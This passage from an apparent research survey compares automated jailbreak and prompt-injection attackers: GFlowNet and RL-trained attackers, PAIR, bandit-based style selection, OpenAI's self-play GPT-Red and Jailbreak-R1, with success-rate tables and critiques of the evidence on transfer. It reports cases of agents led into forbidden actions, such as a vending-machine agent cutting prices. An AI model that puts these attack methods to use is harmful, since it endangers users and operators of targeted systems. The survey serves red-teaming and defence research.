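If only two prompts existed, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually write the first one every time. A GFlowNet would write it 53% of the time and the other 47%. Training minimises the loss

$$\big(\log Z+\log\pi_\phi(p)-\log R(p)\big)^2$$

which is zero for every prompt exactly when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the attacker has to learn an estimate of $Z$ as it goes.

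Lee and colleagues used this method to attack Gemma-2b-it, with a reward that combined the toxicity of the reply and the fluency of the prompt. On its own, the method had a success rate of only 12%, which they attributed to how rarely attacks on a safety-trained model earn any reward. But training had produced many good prompts, so they trained the original attacker to imitate those, much as AmpleGCG does with suffixes. The success rate rose to 85%, and on the ten other models it ranged from 23% to 77%. It was 77% on Gemma-1.1-2b-it, where the collapsed attacker had scored zero.

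The imitation stage is also quick, taking two hours in a run against Llama-2-7B-Chat after almost 42 hours of GFlowNet training. The team could adapt the attacker to a new target by rescoring the stored prompts on that model and repeating only the imitation stage, which worked better than using the old attacker unchanged.

GFlowNets can collapse too. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, the standard version succeeded with 94% of its prompts but found only about 18 distinct attacks. They blame poor estimates of $Z$ and removed it from the loss by comparing prompts in pairs:

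$$\left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(p_1)}{\pi_\phi(p_2)}-\log\frac{R(p_1)}{R(p_2)}\right]^2$$

Their method also ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise, and gives no reward for gibberish. The attacker found 134 distinct attacks, with a success rate of 93%. But on Gemma3-4B, which it had not trained against, it found only about 35, with a success rate of 15%.

Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, applied Lee and colleagues' two-stage method to Gemma3-4B itself, again counting toxic replies as successes. The method raised the success rate from 8% to 79%. They also trained attackers in English and Turkish and tested both on the larger Gemma3-12B. The English attacks kept most of their success, while the Turkish ones lost much of theirs. Ozcam and colleagues suspect that the Turkish attacks were too similar to one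 another. That would fit the earlier results, but a test with one pair of models can't rule out other differences between the languages.

### Which parts of the training matter

Some reinforcement-learning attacks don't train a language model. *When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLbreaker, in which a small neural network takes the current jailbreak prompt as input and picks one of five ways to edit it, such as shortening or rephrasing. A separate language model then makes the edit. The reward is the similarity between the target's reply and a reference answer from a model without safety training. Choosing among five edits is much easier to learn than choosing every word, and a version of the network that picked individual tokens never succeeded.

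In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of this design matter. They attacked four open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and repeated each training run five times. They counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply resembled the reference answer and contained no refusal words.

They conclude that graded rewards and long episodes, meaning more edits before starting afresh, matter most. The results are more mixed than that:

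- **Reward.** A graded reward did slightly better than a yes-or-no reward on two Llama models (37% against 32% on the smaller one). On Qwen3-4B the yes-or-no reward won by 63% to 46%, and it also won on Tiny Aya, a model from Cohere.
- **Episode length.** Longer episodes helped on the Llama models. Five edits worked best on Qwen3-4B, and on Tiny Aya the length hardly mattered.
- **Choice of edits.** Doubling the number of available edits from five to ten made the attacks worse, probably because the network had more to learn from the same amount of experience.
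- **Training requests.** Twenty requests gave better results than either 5 or 520.
- **Algorithm.** PPO and a quite different algorithm, DDQN, performed about equally well.

The team suggests that graded rewards help when successes are rare. This fits their finding that the graded reward worked better in every combination once they put safety filters around the targets. The suggestion doesn't fully explain the split between the unfiltered models, because Qwen3-4B refused plain harmful requests about as often as the smaller Llama model did. The best settings for one target were often not the best for another, so someone training a separate attacker for each model may have to tune the training again each time, which adds to the cost.

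### Specialists on unfamiliar targets

Chen and colleagues also tested RLbreaker agents on models they had not trained on. Each agent brought along the prompt templates from its training, so the test mixes prompt transfer with attacker transfer. GPT-4 judged the jailbreaks, on older models:

| Trained against | Success on Vicuna-7B | Success on Llama-2-7B | Success on Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
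| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-7B | 75% | 74% | 29% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 61% | 27% | 100% |

On each model, the agent trained on that model did best, by 25 to 47 points. This large advantage doesn't measure the specialisation gap, because each competing agent had trained on one other model, not many.

Chen and colleagues argue that an agent trained against a well-defended model such as Llama-2 has to learn better strategies, which then work easily on Vicuna. But on Mixtral, the agent trained against weakly defended Vicuna did almost twice as well as the one trained against Llama-2. Feng and colleagues also found that the robustness of the training target affects how well an attacker transfers. All of their conversational attackers had some success on unseen models.

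*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) tested one specialist on a much wider range of models. The attacker talks to an AI agent that can use tools, such as email or banking software, and tries to get the agent to take an action it would normally refuse. This is neither an ordinary chat jailbreak nor a prompt injection. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the forbidden action, so the main result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

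They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to attack the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. So that some attacks would succeed during training, half of the attempts were against a version of the target without instructions to be vigilant about security. Training took 156 GPU-hours. On 41 new tasks, the success rate rose from 1.7% to 67.0%, and ASR@10 rose from 15.0% to 80.4%. The initial success rate was low partly because they chose tasks on which the untrained attacker almost always failed against this target.

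They then ran the attacker on eleven other models without training it further. The figures below for the untrained attacker are from the better of two sets of instructions.

| Target | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (training target) | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 45.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 39.2% |
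| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 70B | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The trained attacker's 56% on Gemini was only about 15 points above the untrained attacker's 41%. On the last three models, the trained attacker did slightly worse than the untrained one. Model family was also a poor predictor of transfer, since the attack worked far better on DeepSeek V3.1 than on the 14-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

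Meta-SecAlign-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training against prompt injection, yet it was the easier of the two models to attack. Nellessen and Kachman ran it without the separate channel for untrusted text that its defence relies on, so this result is weak evidence of how well it resists injection when set up as intended.

The attacker learned to send short, command-like messages rather than to persuade gradually, as the team had expected. A version limited to one message did almost as well in training as one allowed three turns. Relying on one style probably helps explain the uneven results. GPT-5 Nano refused 99% of the trained attacker's attempts, compared with 62% to 85% of the untrained attacker's.

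## Giving the attacker information about its target

An attacker trained against one model stores what it has learned in its weights, so adapting it to another model usually means more training. The alternative is to leave the weights alone and change what the attacker reads. This is the extra input $c_M$ that a target-conditioned attacker receives, and it can arrive by three routes:

- Someone tells the attacker the name of the model it faces.
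- Someone gives it a description of that model, or a record of which attacks have worked on it before.
- The attacker begins with nothing and learns from the target's replies during the attack.

Learning from the target's replies is by far the most common way for an attacker to get information about it. Most of the jailbreak attacks that Xu and colleagues catalogue need repeated feedback from the target. Unlike *Red-TTT*, the methods below don't change the attacker's weights during the attack.

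### What the information is worth in a toy example

Suppose there are two target models and three attack strategies, with these success rates:

| Strategy | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 80% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

The attacker is equally likely to face either model. If it knows which one, it uses whichever of A and B works better on that model and succeeds 80% of the time. If it doesn't know, A and B each average only 45%, so its best choice for a single try is C, at 50%. Knowing the target therefore raises the attacker's success rate by 30 percentage points.

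With two independent tries, the uninformed attacker can use A and then B. On either model, one of these has an 80% chance of working and the other 10%, so the attacker succeeds with probability $1-0.2\times0.9=0.82$. The informed attacker uses the right strategy twice and reaches $1-0.2^2=0.96$. The gap has fallen to 14 points because trying both strategies is a substitute for knowing which to use. With four tries, it is about three points (96.8% against 99.8%). Real attempts on the same request tend to fail together, so an experiment wouldn't follow these numbers exactly, but the number of tries can still change how valuable the information looks.

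An attacker can also learn about its target from its own results. If A fails once, the chance that the target is model 1 drops from 50% to $0.2/(0.2+0.9)$, or about 18%. If the attacker gets one try at each of many requests against the same model, it can use A on the first request, then keep A if it worked and switch to B if it didn't. Its success rate is then 45% on the first request and about 70% on the second. A single observation recovers almost two thirds of the 30 points.

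Information about the target helps the attacker only if the models have different weaknesses. If C worked 80% of the time on both models, even accurate information would not improve the attacker's results.

### Telling the attacker which model it faces

The cleanest experiment would be to train one attacker against many targets, naming the current target in its input, and compare it with an otherwise identical attacker trained without the name. Researchers don't appear to have published this experiment for either jailbreaks or prompt injection, only less direct tests.

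In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), the researchers varied how a fixed piece of planted text addressed the model and its user. The target was GPT-4o, and the figures are prompt-injection success rates:

| How the planted text addressed its readers | Success |
|---|---|
| No names | 12.69% |
| Correct model name | 14.25% |
| Wrong model name | 11.1% |
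| Correct user name | 15.8% |
| Wrong user name | 11.1% |

The correct model name added about 1.6 points, and a wrong one subtracted about as much. The user's name helped twice as much as the correct model name. These effects are small, but the test used a fixed template, in which a name can only make the message more convincing. An attacker model could use the target's name to choose a different attack, which is how the toy example achieves its large gains.

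*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reports that an attacker trained to jailbreak models over several turns of conversation was more general when trained against a mixture of targets than against one. The comparison varied the attacker's training but not its information about the target, so it can't show what labeling the target would add.

An attacker that doesn't know the target model's name may be able to work it out. *LLMmap* (2024) introduced a way to identify which model version an application runs by sending it queries and analysing the answers. If the model is open, the attacker can download a copy and run a gradient-based search on it, even though the application allows only black-box access. *LLMmap* demonstrated this two-stage attack with prompt injection. Here the attacker uses the name to choose which target-specific attack to fetch or build, so it doesn't need a single attacker model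 that behaves differently for each name.

### Choosing from a record of past results

The most direct comparison of a generic attacker with one that knows its target is in *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, October 2026), which analysed logged prompt-injection attacks on five models. The attacks were hidden in skill files, which an agent loads for task instructions, and tried to make the agent send data to an outsider.

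The attackers in this comparison chose among six existing templates instead of writing new prompts. Each target model had been tested on three to six of the templates. The attackers made their choices using half of the logged runs. Bhatti and Vaddina scored those choices on the other half and averaged the scores over 200 random splits.

| Attacker | How it chose | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Same template every time | 70.27% |
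| Generic | Best single template for all five models | 70.18% |
| Informed | Best template for each model | 80.62% |

Giving the attacker information about its target raised success by 10.35 points over the static attacker and by 10.44 points over the generic one. The two baselines are nearly equal because the static template was the most successful in the collection, so the generic attacker could not find a better one.

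Most of the gain came from GPT-5.4-mini, where success rose from 53.9% to 95.7%. On GPT-5.4 it rose from 50.4% to 62.9%. For two other models, the informed attacker kept the static template. On GPT-4o its success fell from 59.5% to 57.0%. A record of past results doesn't guarantee a better choice, since a template can do best in one set of runs and slightly worse in the next.

The average also depends on which runs are compared. The logs didn't cover every template under the same conditions, so some of the 10 points could come from easier runs. When Bhatti and Vaddina compared only runs with matching index numbers, the gain over the static attacker shrank to 3.75 points. When they also matched the sandbox setting, it was 1.31 points. They consider that pairing arbitrary, because run number 12 with one template has no connection to run number 12 with another. When they matched runs by their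 actual configurations, the size of the gain depended on how much weight each configuration received. In a resampling test on matched runs, the change in success ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 8.2, and it was negative in 37% of resamples.

The scoring runs also repeated the same few planted texts instead of using new tasks. The result is decent evidence that one of the five models had a weakness the generic choice missed, but weak evidence about how much an attacker would gain on average. The runs didn't test whether a language model could use the same record to write better attacks.

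### Learning from the target's replies

An attacker that learns from replies needs no prior knowledge of its target. The best-known early version is PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, built from ordinary chat models without training any of them. It works like this:

1. The attacker model reads the request and a set of instructions, and writes a jailbreak prompt.
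2. The target answers that prompt without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. A judge scores the reply.
4. If the attempt failed, the prompt, the reply and the score go into the attacker's conversation history. The attacker assesses what to improve and writes another prompt.

The history serves as $c_M$, and it grows with every failed attempt. A refusal can give the attacker more information than the 0 or 1 in the toy example, because its wording may show what triggered it.

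With Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker and a limit of 90 queries per request, PAIR jailbroke these older models on the following shares of 100 requests:

| Target | PAIR success |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 48% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% |

The true rates may have been higher. In a separate check against human annotators, the judge, Llama Guard, missed 47% of successful jailbreaks and counted 7% of failures as successes. PAIR also needed far fewer queries than GCG, which used about 256,000 per request and reached 56% on Vicuna. But adapting to replies helped PAIR little on the most resistant models, since an attacker can't use replies to improve its prompts if every reply is the same refusal.

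Chao and colleagues split PAIR's 90 queries into 30 separate conversations of three attempts each, having found that many short conversations worked better than a few long ones. The attacker could therefore learn from at most two failures in any one conversation. Some of PAIR's success must come from having many tries, which would also help an attacker that ignored the target's replies.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) soon extended the idea by branching from each prompt into several revisions and discarding the unpromising ones. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) lists jailbreak scores for TAP and PAIR on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. TAP scored about 2 to 12 points higher than PAIR on all four Vicuna and Qwen models, but lower on both Llama-2 models, where neither method scored above 15%.

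Later attackers are stronger models with more elaborate memories. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, published in *Nature Communications*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four reasoning models a system prompt and had them plan and carry out whole conversations with nine target models. The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14% on 70 harmful requests. That is 68 of the 70, so the figure apparently counts a request as a success if any attacker succeeded with it against any target, which is a much easier standard than averaging the success rates of individual pairings.

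*ATTCK-R* (2026) describes a jailbreak attacker with two kinds of memory. The first is a running summary of the current conversation, which covers how the target has been refusing, what progress the attacker has made and which tactics it has used. After every turn, the judge updates this summary with a score of 0, 1 or 2 and a short reason. If the conversation fails, the attacker returns to an earlier turn of its choice and plans a new route from there. The second memory stores successful tactics for use on later requests. OpenAI similarly let GPT-Red carry lessons across ten tasks in a prompt-injection test.

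Other 2026 work focuses on learning more from each failed attempt. *Metis* (2026) has the attacker diagnose why an attempt failed and change its strategy during the exchange. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), the judge gives the attacker feedback on several aspects of a failed attempt, and the attacker has a fixed number of queries. That attacker knows nothing about the target's design or safety training, so it can learn about the target only through the target's replies.

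Testing whether such feedback matters requires a control in which the attacker gets the same number of tries without it. *AgentRedBench* (2026) includes such a control for prompt injection against agents connected to business software. It ran the same 96 scenarios against a version of Claude Haiku in three ways: one attempt, three attempts with the same planted text, and three attempts in which the attacker rewrote the text using the judge's feedback.

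Rewriting beat replaying by only about four points when the material also contained explicit cues that appeared to come from the operator. Those cues helped the text succeed whether or not anyone adapted it. Rewriting had a larger advantage without the cues, which the researchers consider the fairer test. Comparing three adaptive attempts with a single attempt would have credited adaptation with any gain from the two extra tries.

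### Learning which strategy suits which target

Instead of revising each prompt, an attacker can keep a set of strategies and learn which of them works best on the target. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to spend some plays exploring the machines and the rest on whichever looks best. If $X_t$ is the reward on try $t$ and $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best strategy, the cost of not knowing that strategy in advance is the regret:

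$$R(T)=T\mu^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}X_t\Big]$$

With yes-or-no rewards, this is how many fewer successes the attacker gets on average over $T$ tries than an informed attacker that always uses the best strategy.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) uses bandit algorithms to choose from a list of existing jailbreaks. Testing all $n$ of them on each of $T$ requests would take $nT$ replies from the target, so the attacker usually tries one per request and learns only how that one did. After this learning phase, it draws jailbreaks from the learned distribution for the requests of interest. Some versions also take the wording of the request into account, since the best jailbreak may depend on the subject as well as the target. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a similar method to learn which combinations of instructions to give the attacker.

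Ziakas and colleagues combined a bandit with trained attackers. They trained ten LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights) for Mistral-7B, each for writing jailbreaks in a different style, such as slang. They used a version of GRPO with a reward that depended only on whether Llama Guard classified the attacker's prompt as unsafe. Because training involved no target model, the adapters are not specific to any target. The system adapts to its target only during the attack, when the bandit chooses which adapter writes the next prompt.

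The team tested two selection rules. The simpler one, called ε-greedy, uses the style with the best record 90% of the time and a random style otherwise. The other, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives a bonus to styles it has rarely tried. In its standard form, it picks the style with the largest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the success rate of style $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the attacker has used it, and $c$ sets how much to explore.

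They compared Red-Bandit with Atoxia, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning whose prompts were optimised for one source model and then reused on others. On three OpenAI models, with keyword matching as the judge, the jailbreak results were:

| Target | Atoxia ASR@1 | Red-Bandit (UCB) ASR@1 | Atoxia ASR@10 | Red-Bandit (UCB) ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.4% | 30.8% | 92.7% | 98.1% |
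| GPT-4o mini | 55.6% | 24.0% | 88.3% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.2% | 29.8% | 82.4% | 93.3% |

Atoxia won every comparison with one attempt per request, and Red-Bandit won every comparison with ten. A bandit has to use some of its attempts to explore before it can benefit from what it learns. Keyword matching probably inflates the absolute figures, as it did for AdvPrompter. On HarmBench, with a trained classifier as the judge, the UCB version of Red-Bandit had an ASR@10 of 65.5% on Llama-2-7B and 52.0% on Qwen-7B.

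A further test separated the bandit from the training. The target was Llama-3.1-8B, with one attempt per request and the ε-greedy rule:

| Attacker | Random choice of style | Bandit's choice of style |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained experts | 55.8% | 58.7% |

Choosing the style raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points for the untrained attacker but only 3 for the trained one. Judging by the percentages, the test set appears to have had 104 requests, so the 3-point gain is three more successes, which could easily be luck. Perhaps training improved the weaker styles enough that the choice mattered less. The bandit also had very little data, about ten tries per style if they were spread evenly.

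Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the bandit's choices can reveal each model's particular weaknesses. If so, the two selection rules, ε-greedy and UCB, should use the same style most often against a given model, but they often didn't. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, ε-greedy used one style in 71% of its attempts, and UCB used that style in 10%. The style UCB used most made up 6% of ε-greedy's attempts. On Llama-3.1-8B, both rules used the same style most. Because ε-greedy explores so little, it can settle on the first style that works reasonably well, so its most-used style may reflect the order of its early successes as much as any weakness in the target.

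## One attacker trained against many models

Red-Bandit trains its adapters without any target model and adapts to the target only during the attack. Other teams train a single attacker against a pool of target models. They hope it will learn attacks that work across the pool and on models outside it, including models that don't exist yet.

### Drawing targets and combining rewards

In the simplest setup, the trainers draw one test case and one target from the pool each round. The attacker writes a group of prompts, the chosen target answers all of them, and the training algorithm compares the prompts as it would if there were only one target. Over many rounds, this maximises the average success rate across the pool, with each target weighted by how often the trainers draw it.

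The easiest targets can dominate that average. Suppose half of all prompts work on a weak model in the pool, and one in a thousand works on a strong one. The trainers draw both models equally often and use eight prompts per group. The attacker can learn from groups that contain both successes and failures, which make up about 99% of the groups against the weak model but only 0.8% of those against the strong one. About 99% of the useful groups therefore come from the weak model, and the attacker mostly learns what works there.

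GRPO pushes slightly the other way, because dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. For yes-or-no rewards and very large groups, the average update for a case with success rate $s$ is

$$\frac{\nabla_\phi s}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}=\nabla_\phi\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{s}\,\big)$$

A small improvement at a success rate of 1% then counts about five times as much as an equal improvement at 50%. With groups of eight, it counts only 1.4 times as much, which does little to correct the imbalance.

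Trainers can instead send every prompt to every target. Averaging the rewards gives the same objective as before with less noise, but it takes more replies from the targets. Multiplying the rewards is much stricter:

$$r_{\text{all}}(z,p)=\prod_{M\in\mathcal M} r_M(z,p)$$

A prompt now receives a reward only if it works on every model in the pool, the condition Liao and Sun used to filter suffixes for their shared generator. If prompts succeed on three targets 60%, 30% and 5% of the time, and the successes are independent, only 0.9% of prompts would work on all three. About 93% of groups of eight prompts would then receive no reward.

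To help the attacker learn to jailbreak hard targets, trainers can train on those targets more often, or start with weak targets and move on to stronger ones. They can also train the targets alongside the attacker, so that the targets start out easy and become harder.

The scoring may need to differ between targets too. *Not All Turns Matter* trained one conversational jailbreak attacker jointly against Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. When a conversation fails, the method penalises messages whose harmfulness was unusual compared with the same stage of successful conversations with that target. The right level of harmfulness varies between models. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from an early refusal, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did, so those needed a more cautious opening.

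### A single strategy or a tailored one

An attacker trained against many models can learn to use one widely effective strategy every time, or to test each target first and then pick a strategy that suits it.

An attacker can tailor its prompts to a target only if it can observe something about that target. In the earlier toy example, strategy A suits model 1, B suits model 2, and C works half the time on both. One uncounted practice attempt would raise the attacker's success rate from 50% to about 70%.

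Probing the target helps the attacker only when no single strategy works well enough on the whole pool. Otherwise, training rewards the attacker for ignoring the target. Training an attacker that adapts therefore requires targets that resist different attacks, and adding more targets may not achieve that.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is the largest known attempt to train an attacker against many models. It is mainly a prompt-injection attacker. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used self-play, in which the attacker and a population of defenders train against each other. A round goes like this:

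1. The training system draws a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the output of a tool the defender uses, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data.
3. The attacker tries out attacks on that defender, revises them and submits one.
4. Automated checks give the attacker a reward of zero if it broke the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach.
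5. The system places a valid attack in the defender's task and lets the defender continue from there. The practice attempts don't count.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
7. Both models update on their rewards.

The attacker makes its practice attempts in step 3 through a tool that OpenAI calls `defender_model`. The attacker saves an attack in a file, and the tool inserts it, runs the defender and returns the results. These include feedback from judge models and often the probabilities of the defender's words, which an ordinary customer might not see. Those probabilities can show whether a failed attack came close to working. The attacker can also write programs that generate and combine attacks.

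OpenAI tested the tool separately, using an attacker with no special training. The task was direct prompt injection, which OpenAI defines as a message in the conversation that tries to override higher-priority instructions from the system or the developer. With the same number of queries, revising an attack after each result succeeded more often than making independent attempts, and the advantage was greatest with many queries. This is good evidence that the defender's replies contain useful information.

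The training tasks also included indirect injections, hidden in places such as emails, web pages, code files and images. A smaller part of the training covered jailbreaks of safety refusals, where the reward measured how close the reply came to a maximally harmful answer. OpenAI rejected jailbreaks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked the model to rework it, as well as those that didn't resemble a plausible conversation. OpenAI says GPT-Red had some success in every training setting, but the success rates it gives are for prompt injection and don't measure how well GPT-Red jailbreaks models.

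The whole run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. The pool of defenders included OpenAI's most robust earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't say how often it drew each defender or how it balanced easy and hard ones.

In a replica of an indirect prompt-injection contest, OpenAI found that GPT-Red produced a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. GPT-Red's training accounts for only part of this gap. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without access to the defender and substantially better with a tool for querying it, though still not as well as GPT-Red. On ten new data-theft tasks against a coding agent, the two models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

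GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the system, then tested and adapted its messages in a simulation before attacking the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. One success against one system is only weak evidence of how often the attack would work.

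### Training with one defender and with nine

While developing GPT-Red, OpenAI varied the number of defenders and whether they learned during training. The results, all from its prompt-injection work, fit in a small table:

| | Defenders stayed fixed | Defenders also learned |
|---|---|---|
| One defender | Attacks worked mainly on that defender, and collapse was more likely | Attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks |
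| Many defenders | Attacks found against one of nine defenders didn't always work on the other eight | The approach OpenAI chose for GPT-Red |

OpenAI trained an attacker against one fixed defender, which it calls attacker-only training. The attacker became good at beating that defender but did worse on others. OpenAI gives no figures for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. The result is consistent with the poor transfer that Lee and colleagues saw in their collapsed jailbreak attacker.

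Training against a defender that also learns is in some ways like training against a series of targets. In a controlled run on direct injections, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker wasn't simply forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones. Its success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a type of attack, then recovered as the attacker found another. But all these defender versions descend from the same model, and in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, self-play with one defender still often led to collapse. OpenAI reports that a pool of defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to look for each model's own weaknesses.

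OpenAI's main evidence is an experiment with nine fixed defenders. After training an early version of GPT-Red against all nine, OpenAI replayed the attacks found against each defender on the others. Many were less effective there, and OpenAI concludes that the attacker had learned to inspect each defender and tailor its attacks.

Blind trial and error could produce the same pattern. In the example with two models, an attacker could pick A or B at random until one works, learning nothing from its failures. Against model 1 it would end up with A 89% of the time, because A works there 80% of the time and B only 10%. If it submits whichever strategy worked, its final attacks will look tailored to model 1, succeeding 72% of the time there but only 18% of the time on model 2.

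The experiment shows that the nine defenders had different weaknesses and that no single attack had become dominant. To show that training taught the attacker to diagnose those weaknesses, OpenAI would also need to test an attacker that made the same number of attempts without seeing the defender's replies.

OpenAI also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training run on held-out GPT models, including earlier members of the GPT-5 series. The attacks succeeded more often on the earlier models, in some cases nearly twice as often. This is useful evidence that the attacks transfer to older and weaker GPT models. It is much less informative about the next release, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks to make it more robust, or about other companies' models.

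### Jailbreak-R1's three stages

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, trained an attacker for jailbreaks alone. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had it reason about its strategy before writing each prompt. Training had three stages:

- **Cold start.** The attacker learned by imitation from 2,000 examples, each pairing a chain of reasoning with a jailbreak prompt. The team based them on a varied selection from an existing collection of jailbreaks.
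- **Warm-up.** The attacker practised on 1,000 requests using GRPO, with no target model involved. It earned one reward for keeping to the original request and another for writing prompts that differed from the rest of their group.
- **Jailbreak training.** The attacker trained on 5,000 more requests, now with replies from a target. Successful prompts earned 1 plus the reward for variety, and failures earned nothing.

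The rewards in the last two stages were

$$R_{\text{warm}}=R_{\text{consistency}}+R_{\text{diversity}},\qquad R_{\text{jailbreak}}=\begin{cases}1+R_{\text{diversity}} & \text{if the jailbreak worked}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $R_{\text{diversity}}$ depends on how a prompt ranks for variety within its group and lies between 0 and 1. An unusual prompt that fails earns nothing in the last stage, so the attacker can't score well through variety alone.

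Guo and colleagues made three weakened copies of the target by fine-tuning it on harmful questions and answers for different lengths of time. They trained the attacker against the weakest copy first and the strongest last to avoid a long run of failures. When they trained it against the original target from the start, it succeeded too rarely for the reward to rise steadily.

The three targets in this stage were versions of one model that differed in how strongly they resisted attack. They therefore formed a sequence of difficulty levels rather than a pool of models with separate weaknesses.

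Guo and colleagues then tested the attacker on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and several Llama and Qwen models. Its success rate averaged about 65%, ranging from 36% on Claude 3.5 to 89.5% on Vicuna-7B. It beat all seven rival methods on every model. Leaving out the cold start lowered the average to about 56% and made the prompts less varied.

*Not All Turns Matter*, a later paper, reports less favourable results. Given a single attempt at each HarmBench request, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 46% against Qwen2.5-7B, 34% against Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% against gpt-oss-20b. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies by trial and error, did better against all three, although it had originally done worse than Jailbreak-R1 on every model tested. Guo and colleagues appear to have allowed up to five attempts in the original tests, which could explain the lower scores but not the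 change in ranking. The 2.5% result also suggests that Jailbreak-R1's broad success on older models didn't carry over to gpt-oss-20b, which was released after it.

### Whether diverse targets explain the transfer

Kwon and colleagues included Jailbreak-R1 in the transfer tests for Stable-GFlowNet, the method that compares prompts in pairs. Each attacker wrote 1,024 prompts for each new target, and any toxic reply again counted as a success. The table shows the number of distinct successful attacks, with the overall success rate in brackets.

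| Attacker | Gemma3-4B | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 24 (2.6%) | 30 (3.3%) | 4 (under 1%) | 78 (9%) |
| Standard GFlowNet | 3 (11.3%) | 6 (32.2%) | 3 (3%) | 6 (31%) |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 31 (3.0%) | 46 (4.7%) | 16 (2%) | 32 (3%) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 31 (3.3%) | 31 (3.6%) | 15 (2%) | 69 (8%) |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 35 (15.0%) | 52 (15.0%) | 37 (18%) | 90 (51%) |

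In-context learning here means prompting a model with examples instead of training it. Rainbow Teaming fills a grid of preset styles and topics with attacks. The paper lists the success rates for Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20B under a percentage heading, as figures such as 0.09. These must be fractions, because 0.09% of 1,024 prompts is less than one prompt, too few for 78 distinct successes.

Kwon and colleagues say Jailbreak-R1 transfers strongly because it was trained across eight diverse models. But Guo and colleagues, who developed it, report that they trained the attacker on weakened copies of one target and used the eight models for testing, so the explanation seems to rest on a mistake.

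Even if the training pool had been diverse, this table couldn't isolate the effect of that diversity. Jailbreak-R1 has 7 billion parameters to Stable-GFlowNet's 1.5 billion, and it reasons before it writes. Its training also began with examples from a large collection of jailbreaks and rewarded variety. Any of these differences could help on a new model. Kwon and colleagues ran the published version without retraining it on their own target, so its training task also differed from the test.

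Jailbreak-R1 does not transfer especially well. It found the second-largest number of distinct attacks on Llama3.2-3B and roughly tied with Rainbow Teaming on Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B. On gpt-oss-20B, it found fewer than half as many as in-context learning, and its success rate was below 5% on all four models. Stable-GFlowNet was trained against only Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found the most distinct attacks on all four, although some of its leads are small compared with the variation between runs.

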